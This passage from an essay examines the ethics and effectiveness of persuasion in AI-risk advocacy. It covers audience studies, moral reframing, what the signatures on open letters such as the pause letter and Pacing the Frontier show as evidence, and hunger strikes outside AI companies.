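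The 20-point rise in the median estimate makes the change sound bigger than it was, because the median could only move in whole ranges. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This pattern would make sense if the arguments themselves persuaded people, since an argument gives less reason to update to someone who already knows it. But newcomers may also be more easily impressed by a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares point out that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them, and they take this as further evidence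 that people were updating their beliefs, but a charismatic speaker with bad arguments might have the same effect.

The study had no control group, and the 89 respondents were about half of an audience that had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. Some may have felt they ought to report more worry afterwards, although the survey was anonymous. The organisers waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and the talk might have changed their answers. One of the two researchers was also the speaker. A future study could randomly assign some people to read a transcript instead of attending. If the readers changed their minds as much as the audience did, Soares's manner would be a less likely explanation for the change.

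*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that reading about the danger did little to change the views of people who work on AI. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One statement was that we can always turn AI systems off if they misbehave. The four texts were an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a WIRED article that did not mention extinction and served as a control.

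Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Readers rated Russell's excerpt as the most convincing, but it did not clearly change their views more than the others. Asking people which message they find most compelling, as Trippenbach and colleagues did, may therefore be a poor way to predict which will change their minds. Some of the experts did engage with the arguments, though. One objected that a text had naively extended a trend line into the future, and another complained of drama without evidence.

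People can also help write the message that persuades them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that helps someone write a story about her own life in which a distant risk has come true. She answers questions about her circumstances, and an AI model drafts the opening and suggests phrases as she writes. In one experiment with 1,007 people, the stories were about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist caused by cuts to science funding. In another with 894 people, they were about a cyberattack on satellites.

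Writing a story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.16 in the first but 0.54 in the second. So making a risk feel closer does not reliably change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising, but they also used different policy questions, which may explain some of the gap.

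Neither experiment was about AI catastrophe, but advocates could use the same technique. They could ask a mother to write, with a computer's help, about the week her town lost power and her children's school closed because of an AI system that nobody could stop. This might help her grasp how bad a catastrophe would be, but not how likely one is, because the story assumes that one has happened. If writing it made her think a catastrophe was more likely, she would be treating made-up details as evidence.

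### Whether learning to persuade is dishonest

Some advocates are uneasy about studying persuasion at all. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post about talking to the public after alarming AI incidents, the writer admits to having read little about persuasion because "learning to be persuasive has always seemed dishonest", but now thinks this is mostly an emotional hang-up. The advice that seemed right to the writer was to earn people's trust, treat them with respect and give them time to think instead of pressing them for a quick decision, none of which requires lying. The writer also advises against overstating one's certainty, since busy listeners who hear that there is a 99% chance of doom will decide that the speaker is crazy without waiting for the assumptions behind the number.

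Someone who is still uneasy about testing messages could answer that the habit is dangerous, because an advocate who spends years learning what moves people may stop noticing whether she is giving them reasons. That is a good argument for caution, but it would also count against learning to teach, and an advocate who refuses to learn how she comes across may confuse or insult people without meaning to.

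The writer adds that these techniques probably don't work for people who don't have the truth on their side. This is too optimistic about trust, which fraudsters are often good at winning. It is more plausible about giving people time to think, because they are more likely to notice the flaws in a bad argument if they can check it. Testers could therefore ask the same people again a week later and choose the message whose effect had lasted.

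## Recasting the risk in the audience's own values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values the audience holds, whether or not the speaker holds them. An advocate might tell a church that superintelligence would be a false god, then tell a trade union that it would destroy its members' bargaining power. Few people do this without prompting. In a 2015 study, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives. Fewer than one in ten appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly, such as loyalty. Conservatives asked to persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States were no more likely to appeal to liberals' values.

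### Whether it works

In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Feinberg and Willer randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short articles. One presented environmental damage as harm. Another presented it as contamination, with a picture of a person drinking dirty water, because conservatives tend to care more about purity than liberals do. The third was about the history of neckties. Liberals cared more about the environment than conservatives did after reading about harm or neckties, but the two groups did not differ significantly after reading about contamination.

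In the 2015 study, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading about equal rights. Jan Voelkel and Feinberg extended the idea to candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Conservatives who read a criticism of Donald Trump based on loyalty supported him less than those who read one based on fairness. Liberals supported Hillary Clinton less when the criticism of her was based on fairness.

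These results are encouraging, but participants read one short text and answered questions straight afterwards, so the experiments don't show how long the effects last or whether they would survive a counterargument. The environmental articles also differed in more than the values they appealed to. Dirty drinking water threatens readers' own health more directly than a felled forest does, so the article about contamination may have given conservatives a better reason to care. None of the experiments was about AI. Reframing should help most when people reject a position because they associate it with their opponents, so it may help less with AI catastrophe, which may not divide people so neatly by party.

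### Geoffrey Miller's talk to national conservatives

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence well above 50%, tried to reach such an audience in September 2025 by speaking at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff. He thought AI safety campaigners, who mostly lean left, were neglecting possible allies on the right while Republicans held power.

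Miller began with extinction, then said that many people seem strangely unconcerned about it, so he would describe what superintelligence would ruin even if everyone survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of Californian leftists, and permanent unemployment would stop husbands from being breadwinners. No human could compete with an artificial girlfriend or boyfriend, he predicted, and the people building superintelligence would worship it as a god. He wanted governments to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

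The argument about work hardly depends on conservative values. Miller said that AI companies promise to pay enough tax to support everyone who loses a job, and asked how long they would keep paying. A union organiser could ask the same question without Miller's references to husbands, and one person who read the talk online thought it should appeal even more to the left.

His comparison with immigration is weaker. Miller said that conservatives who want strong borders should also protect "our digital borders against invasion by alien intelligences", and that anyone worried about immigrants' birth rates should wait to see how fast AI systems copy themselves. Copying does matter, since a program with thousands of copies could be very hard to shut down. But that is equally true for people who welcome immigrants, and "alien" means foreign in one case and non-human in the other. A listener who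 dislikes immigration learns nothing about AI from the comparison, though some of his hostility may carry over. A speaker who thought this hostility unjust would also be strengthening it for the sake of a different cause. (Miller called himself a conservative and may have meant what he said about borders.)

The reader who thought the argument about work should appeal to the left also asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism, the movement to enhance or transcend human nature through technology. This reader thought that if he didn't, it was a bit disrespectful and manipulative to talk as though he shared his listeners' fears. Miller replied that he had considered himself an atheist for several decades and was now an agnostic. He accepted modest genetic selection for health or intelligence, but objected to replacing humanity with machines. So he did oppose transhumanism,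 but probably less broadly than some of his listeners assumed.

The talk is harder to defend on religion. Miller asked the audience to treat developers of superintelligence as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". "Our faith" implies that he has one. He may have meant only the country's religious tradition, but most attendees would have identified as Christian, and many could easily have taken him for a fellow believer.

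### Offering a reason one does not accept

In *Power and persuasion* (2016), Keith Dowding sets out conditions for democratic persuasion that forbid speakers from appealing to reasons they reject or emotions they do not share. These conditions would rule out much moral reframing. Dowding concedes that perhaps no actual persuasion fully meets them, and he offers them as a standard for judging how manipulative an attempt is.

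The case for such a standard is that people usually assume an argument has at least convinced the person giving it. If she secretly thinks it is worthless, they are relying on a check she never made.

Gorin describes a presidential candidate, Jones, who takes advantage of something similar. Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he regularly quotes Scripture when he defends his policies, although he is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. Voters infer that he is like them and support him. Gorin thinks it plausible that Jones has manipulated them, even though he has not bypassed their reasoning. His plan would fail if they could not work out what a candidate's love of Scripture suggests about him. Their inference is sensible, but it starts from a false impression that Jones created.

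Dowding's conditions explain what is wrong with Jones, but they also seem to condemn innocent people. A childless doctor can surely appeal to a mother's fear when she warns her that her baby needs treatment, even if the doctor has never felt a parent's fear herself. A man who cannot have a vaccine for medical reasons can still recommend it to his neighbours. Dowding and a co-author later relaxed the rule about reasons to allow cases like his. The speaker must now think that the reason supports the claim, even if other reasons outweigh it in her own case. She must also try to give relevant and truthful information, and must not hide anything important about her intentions.

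### Reasoning from conjecture

The political philosopher John Rawls described an honest way to argue from premises one rejects, which he called reasoning from conjecture. A speaker works out what other people's basic beliefs probably are and tries to show what follows from them. Rawls insisted that she explain her intentions openly and say that she does not assert those premises herself. He had in mind showing religious citizens that their faith allows them to support a constitutional democracy. Using the method to win support for a pause in AI development goes beyond that, but the same safeguards make sense.

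Micah Schwartzman (2012) developed the idea in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*. He defended it against the objections that it is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs. Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, adds that the speaker must be open-minded, meaning willing to change her own view if the discussion gives her good reason to.

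Clayton and Stevens discuss Wong's example of Bernie Sanders, who spoke in 2015 at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders described himself as a secular Jew, then quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should see income inequality as one of the great moral issues of the time. Clayton and Stevens accept that a speaker can do this sincerely, but they worry that the audience may not believe it. An outsider who explains what a religion really requires can seem biased, since he wants a particular answer, and arrogant, since his listeners have lived by their faith for years. Admitting that he doesn't share their faith may make them suspect him of hiding how silly he finds it. He may also not know enough about the religion. Clayton and Stevens therefore think that fellow believers should usually do the persuading.

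This is advice about what will succeed, and it also gives a dishonest speaker a motive to deceive. If listeners distrust an admitted outsider, such a speaker may be tempted to pose as an insider.

### Three speakers in one church

Suppose three people give the same talk to the same congregation. Each says that, according to Genesis, God put the earth in human care, that building superintelligence would hand it over to something else, and that Christians should therefore support a pause. All three are frightened of AI and think the conclusion follows from the premises. Esther is a Christian. Neil says at the start that he is an atheist and will argue from the congregation's beliefs because he wants their support. Victor is also an atheist, but he introduces himself as a fellow Christian.

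Only Esther meets Dowding's original conditions. Neil and Victor fail them, since neither accepts that God put the earth in anyone's care. But it seems wrong to treat Neil and Victor alike, because Neil has hidden nothing.

The relaxed version separates Victor, who is dishonest about himself, from Neil, who is not. Whether Neil also gives a reason he accepts depends on what he is claiming. He claims only that people who believe Genesis should support a pause, and he thinks their belief is a good reason for them to do so. If he claimed instead that a pause is right because of what Genesis says, he would be giving a reason he doesn't accept.

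Victor is manipulative because he gives the congregation a false belief about himself that helps persuade them. They will think that someone who shares their faith and knows about AI has considered the two together and found that they point to a pause. If that were true, it would be some evidence for his conclusion. Esther gives them that evidence honestly. Victor's atheism can't be what makes him manipulative, because Neil, who gives them only the argument, holds the same beliefs about God, AI and the argument.

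A fourth speaker might quote Genesis without saying what he believes. Most people in a church would assume that he was a Christian, though nobody in a university seminar would. If he knows this, his silence in the church can mislead people almost as much as Victor's lie. He does not have to disclose everything, however. A recovering alcoholic can recommend the local brewery over a multinational without explaining why he doesn't drink, because nobody would trust his opinion of the companies any less if they knew.

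Neil could be honest about his beliefs and still mislead his audience by using an argument he thinks is bad. In Genesis, God also tells people to subdue the earth, and Neil might think this gives Christians just as strong a reason to build powerful machines. If he left the verse out because it would weaken his case, he would be presenting an argument he thinks is bad as a good one. Esther, who believes every word of Genesis, could do the same.

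On the indifference account, all three speakers might be manipulating the congregation, since each could have chosen Genesis only because churches respond to it. Neil's best defence is that he chose it to show Christians a reason they already have.

A mostly atheist campaign group could follow Clayton and Stevens's advice and send Esther. That would deceive nobody if she chose her own arguments and said who had invited her. But if the group wrote her a script that its members thought was bad theology, it would be using her sincerity to promote an argument it did not believe.

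### Different reasons for different audiences

An organisation that reframes its message for every audience may end up with supporters who want different things. Suppose it tells a union that a pause would protect jobs, a church that it would keep the earth in human care, and defence hawks that it would protect the country from dangerous foreign AI. All three claims could be true. People in a democracy often support the same law for different reasons, and nobody has to hide this. Miller told his American audience that Xi Jinping might agree to stop building superintelligence if he saw that it would ruin what Chinese people love and take power from the Communist Party.

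But each reason may also support a policy other than a pause. A union member who is worried only about her job might be satisfied with a guaranteed income. A conservative father who objects to left-wing AI tutors might be satisfied with a conservative one. Neither would make a catastrophe less likely. The hawks might even conclude that their own country should build superintelligence first, which is nearly the opposite of a pause. Miller addressed this by saying that an American superintelligence would ruin everything his listeners valued in America. If he had left that out, some of them might have decided that America should try to win the race.

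An advocate can mislead people in this way while believing both his conclusion and every reason he gives. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey describes someone who argues honestly for a view but leaves out a true fact because he fears it would mislead his listeners into rejecting the view. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, provided the listeners have no compelling reason to expect the omission. For example, the organisation might know that a pause would make some union members lose their jobs building data centres, but not mention it because it is convinced that superintelligence would harm them far more. Experienced union negotiators may expect campaigners to present only their own side, but a congregation listening to a guest speaker probably won't.

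The organisation could avoid most of this by writing down exactly what it wants governments to do and giving every audience the same page. It could still tell the union about jobs and the church about Genesis, but the union would also read about the building work its members might lose, and the hawks would see that the pause applies to their own country.

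## Open letters and lists of signatories

An open letter lets people who hold a view for different reasons sign one text, and their names can persuade people who never read it. Someone who hears that a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a warning may become more worried without knowing exactly what they warned of. Whether that reaction makes sense depends on what the signatures are evidence of.

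### Four letters

The best-known early example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. On 22 March 2023, the institute called on AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories include Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures.

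On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement, which Meyer (2023) quotes in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. It calls for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The statement proposes no policy. Hendrycks told The New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

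In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the total later passed 134,000. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, lists the last three before the scientists.

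*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out in late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its signatories work at AI companies and include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The list had 1,134 names on its first day, according to a copy by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,300 a week later, when the US congressman Gottheimer (2026) declared his support in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

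Who signs an open letter depends a good deal on what it calls for. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Musk was the only AI company leader to sign the pause letter, that all the major ones signed the extinction statement, which called for no restrictions, and that none had signed the Superintelligence Statement by October 2025. A company leader who doesn't sign may therefore think AI is safe, or may simply not want to stop building it.

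### When a signature is evidence

A signature on an open letter is a kind of testimony, offered to readers as evidence that what the letter says is true. It is good evidence only if the signatory is competent to judge the particular claim, is sincere, reached her view at least partly independently of the other signatories, and understands the text as its readers do.

People who sign an open letter may be experts on only some of its claims. Suppose a letter says that AI agents could soon copy themselves onto computers where nobody can find them, and that inspectors could verify a worldwide pause. Priya, who builds agents, is a good judge of the first claim but has never thought about inspections. Henrik, a former nuclear inspector, is in the opposite position. If both sign, each signature covers both claims, so readers may think that two experts support each claim when only one does.

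Job titles are also only a rough guide to expertise. *Pacing the Frontier* accurately describes its signatories as employees of frontier AI companies, but they include a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta. These three may have thought hard about the subject, but their jobs give readers little reason to assume so.

Prince Harry's signature is almost no evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If he signed because Hinton had convinced him, his signature adds nothing to Hinton's. But famous signatories can be evidence on other questions, such as public support, which the Superintelligence Statement makes a condition for lifting the ban. The signatures of both Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, are some evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines. A famous name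 can also get people to read the text, which is harmless if they then judge it on its merits.

Signatories' honesty is easier to trust when they have something to lose by signing. Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* and its chief executive signed it, so an Anthropic employee risked little by adding her name and may even have pleased her boss. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the letter. A Meta employee's signature may therefore be slightly better evidence of sincere concern.

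### What Bruce Schneier thought he was signing

Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Newspapers then announced that experts were warning of extinction. On 1 June 2023, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison. He put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

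He was careless, since "extinction" is the fifth word, but the wording makes the mistake easy to make. The sentence states that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority and presupposes that the risk exists. The comparison with pandemics also draws attention away from extinction, because few people expect a pandemic to kill everyone.

Schneier was honest and knows a lot about the security of technology, but his signature was no evidence that AI could cause extinction, because he and his readers understood the text differently. Few signatories publish an account of what they had in mind, so nobody knows how many misread the text, though one case among hundreds doesn't suggest that most did.

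Even signatories who noticed the word committed to very little, because the statement gives no probability or date. Daniel, who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, could sign it in good conscience, since even that chance of extinction would mean 8 million expected deaths. Someone who puts the chance above 95% could sign it too. Schneier quotes three critics, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off.

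Longer texts don't necessarily avoid the problem. The Future of Life Institute says in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff wrote the pause letter after consulting a few experts, that the other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, and that not all of them fully agree with it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec interviewed some of the early signatories. Many hoped to speed up regulation, and many thought the public had a distorted picture of AI as either an existential threat or a miraculous solution. It would therefore be a mistake to read their names as a list of people who expected extinction.

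Readers of *Pacing the Frontier* may instead underestimate the danger that many signatories have in mind. The letter gives the need to "address emerging risks" as one reason for buying time. Nate Soares suspects that readers will think of today's misbehaving agents, while many signatories mean machines that could replace humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. He agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but defends it because it lets people sign without endorsing one view of the danger.

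That is a fair defence if readers take the signatures only as support for the request, since people may want the same tools for different reasons. But the organisers misled readers, at least by the standard of the trickery account, if they expected them to underestimate how worried the signatories were. By that standard, people who draft an alarming text would also mislead readers if they expected them to overestimate the signatories' worry.

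Journalists can also change a letter's meaning. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the ability to slow down, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that they weren't calling for a stop or a pause. Gold's headline said they were calling for a slowdown. Some were, including an OpenAI researcher who commented beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But an Anthropic employee wrote that he didn't think the pace was dangerous yet, and a Google scientist warned that slowing down could do more harm than good if governments did it carelessly.

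### Why counting names misleads

The pause letter's 31,810 signatures do not by themselves show overwhelming support. The Global Warming Petition Project, an American campaign against limits on greenhouse gases, lists 31,487 people with science degrees who deny that there is convincing evidence of catastrophic warming from those gases. So many people have science degrees that a determined organiser can find tens of thousands of them to sign something most specialists reject.

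A list of signatories is more informative when readers know how many people could have signed. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate from the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, which used LinkedIn to count employees. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of the three together. Yet Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a "chilling consensus" among "America's AI architects". Signatures from 4% of staff don't establish a consensus among employees, though the other 96% didn't necessarily disagree, since many may not have heard of the letter yet or may have feared annoying their employer.

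Even a thousand signatures from real experts are worth less than a thousand separate opinions. Colleagues read the same papers and talk to each other at lunch, so when one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose *n* people each estimate the chance of catastrophe. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. (A correlation of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always make the same error.) The variance of the average estimate is

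σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. If the two averages are equally reliable, then

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, this gives

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 9.9.

The thousand people therefore carry about as much weight as ten independent ones. Adding more names hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*.

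| People | Weight if *r* = 0.01 | Weight if *r* = 0.1 | Weight if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 134,015 | 99.9 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The correlation here is between people's errors, not their opinions. Astronomers agree that the Earth orbits the Sun, but this doesn't weaken their testimony if they agree because each has responded to good evidence. To measure the correlation directly, we would need to know the right answers to a number of similar questions. Nobody has those answers for AI catastrophe, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

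The formula also assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that errors are equally correlated between every pair of people. Neither is likely. Anthropic employed 533 of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, and two people at Anthropic probably share more errors than one at Anthropic and one at Meta. More seriously, the formula describes an average that includes the low estimates, but a letter lists only the people who signed.

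By this calculation, recruiting signatories from outside the industry would add more evidence than recruiting more from within it. If ten outsiders were each as reliable as one of the thousand, and their errors were unrelated to everyone else's, they would roughly double the weight of the evidence, from about ten independent estimates to about twenty. A reader would have to weigh the two groups separately to get this benefit, because the ten would barely affect a simple average of all 1,010 estimates.

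The same people also turn up in more than one place. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Mary Phuong all signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A reader who has already considered Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's support for him and Phuong's filmed interview shouldn't count their signatures as the testimony of three more people.

### The objection that signatories select themselves

Critics can object that a letter attracts people who agree with it, so a long list doesn't show what experts in general believe. If a field had 100,000 experts and only 1% were worried, a letter could still collect 1,000 names.

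In 2023, many people dismissed fear of AI catastrophe as something no serious expert shared. Defenders of that year's letters can fairly reply that one serious expert who shares it is enough to refute that, however she came to sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, the preamble to the extinction statement gave a similar purpose, which was to make it widely known that a growing number of experts took some of the most severe risks seriously.

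But Hinton and Bengio would have been nearly enough for that purpose, and the hundreds of other names added little. The reply also doesn't support any stronger claim. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* described the signatories as "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems, which a list of self-selected people can't do. Surveys such as AI Impacts' are a better guide to how common the worry is, even with low response rates, because they also record the answers of people who aren't worried.

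### Testimony and bandwagon pressure

A list of names can also influence people through bandwagon pressure, by showing how many people, or which people, already agree. A reader might sign because she reasons that engineers who build AI agents probably know how the agents behave. She is then treating the names as testimony, and should abandon that reasoning if she learns that the engineers never work on agents. She might instead sign because everyone she admires has signed and she would feel foolish holding out, and the same discovery could easily leave that motive unchanged.

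Psychologists have studied how people respond when told that experts agree. In a typical experiment, one group reads that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming, and another group doesn't. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues found that a single message of this kind raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but changed their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12. Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported similar results in 2024 from 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message changed perceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations and beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, and it did not directly increase support for public action.

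Most people in these experiments seem to have noted that experts agree without simply adopting the experts' view, though many already accepted the science and could not move much closer to that view. Letters about AI may have even less effect on beliefs, because organisers cannot honestly claim that 97% of experts expect a catastrophe.

Bandwagon effects can be larger, at least on small decisions. In 2008 Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius reported that 35.1% of guests in an American hotel reused their towels when a card appealed to the environment, and 44.1% when it said that most other guests reused theirs. In a second experiment, reuse reached 49.3% when the card referred to previous guests in the same room, although their example was hardly better evidence of what to do than that of other guests. The effect isn't reliable, however. In 2014 Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter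 found that cards about other guests did no better than the environmental appeal in two German hotels, where most guests reused their towels anyway.

The number of signatories can also be a good reason to think that coordination is possible. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did needs to know what the rivals think. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. For that purpose, a long list with names from every major company is more useful than a short one, even if the signatories' judgments are highly correlated. But a member of the public who wants to know whether AI is dangerous learns much less from the length of the list.

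### Making a letter better evidence

The simplest improvement is to let people sign separate claims. The Center for AI Safety could have asked its signatories whether AI might cause human extinction, how likely that was, and whether the world should put as much effort into AI risk as into pandemics. Schneier would presumably have answered no to the first question and yes to the last, and no newspaper could have quoted him as believing that AI might cause extinction. Organisers could also ask a few readers and a few likely signatories what a draft means to them.

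Organizers of an open letter could collect everyone's answers before showing anyone who else had signed, so that the answers are more independent. They could then publish how many people they invited and how many declined, and list AI researchers, policy specialists and celebrities separately, with any financial interest beside each name.

Checking identities matters too. The Future of Life Institute admits that someone maliciously added false names to the pause letter before its official release. It says it has since improved its process and that all the names at the top of the list are genuine, but this assurance doesn't cover all 31,810 names. *Pacing the Frontier* let people sign anonymously, and 267 of the first 1,134 did. Anonymity may have protected employees who feared their bosses, but it prevents readers from judging those signatories' competence.

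Comments beside the signatures also help. Seventy of those 1,134 signatories left one, and the comments show how much the signatories disagree. The Superintelligence Statement uses the word "prohibition", but one of the supporters who commented on it said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast.

Most of these changes would shorten the list of signatories. Mowshowitz thinks that *Pacing the Frontier* could have been more explicit only with fewer or less prominent signatories, and busy people are more likely to sign one vague sentence than to fill in a form. Organisers may reasonably choose the vague sentence if they mainly want attention. They should then tell journalists that the signatories agreed only to that sentence, and correct any headline that attributes a stronger claim to the signatories.

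## Hunger strikes and moral pressure

Since 2025 a few people have gone on hunger strike to make AI companies slow down or stop. A hunger strike can do a person lasting harm, whereas signing an open letter takes a minute and usually has no consequences for the signer. Critics can fairly ask whether a hunger strike gives the companies a reason to change or is only emotional blackmail.

### The strikes

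On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, the co-founder of StopAI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He called on the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions". In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks outside a Florida mayor's office over climate change. He ended the Anthropic strike after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, and UnHerd reports that the company did not respond.

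Michaël Trazzi began a second strike a few days later with Denys Sheremet, outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter: he wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt its most advanced AI development if all the other major companies agreed to halt theirs. He told Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi fainted within about a week and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet continued, but he also stopped before Reichstadter did. DeepMind did not respond either, though Trazzi said that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter.

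Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall. On 17 September, dozens of other campaigners marched to City Hall and urged the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

Elliot Callender began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company first sold shares to the public. He objects to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities and each version is better at making the next. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes eight conditions, any one of which would end his hunger strike. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or it could stop all AI development and spend at least 80% of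 its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He would also stop if such a treaty were ratified or if a government order halted self-improvement in the United States. The other four conditions are not demands. For example, he would stop if he found a better use for his time or if his health fell below limits he had set.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that several others sat with Callender on Thanksgiving at a table laid with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day.

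### The charge of emotional blackmail

The charge against the strikers has four premises:

1. A hunger strike adds no evidence about how dangerous AI is.
2. It gives the company a new reason to give in, which is to prevent the striker's death.
3. This reason works by playing on the consciences of the people in charge.
4. Playing on people's consciences to make them do something, without giving them evidence that they should do it, is emotional blackmail.

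The husband in Klenk's example, who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he cooked, fits this description exactly. His threat gives her no information about the food. On the pressure account, penalizing refusal is manipulation, so he manipulates her even if the food is delicious.

Callender's own words give his critics some support. He predicted "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days to pressure them", according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, whose headline presents this as a threat. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) reports the remark third-hand and interprets it instead as reluctance to fast for so long because it would hurt the company's reputation. His words allow both readings, but "to pressure them" suggests he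 intended to do more than inform.

But the remark also weakens the third premise. A company may want to protect its reputation from bad press even if nobody there has a conscience, and a strike brings bad press only if the public thinks the company should have given in. If Callender were starving himself to make Anthropic paint its offices green, most people would blame him. So the pressure depends partly on whether outsiders find his demand reasonable, as it does in a boycott, though people may feel so sorry for a starving 22-year-old that they never consider what he is asking for.

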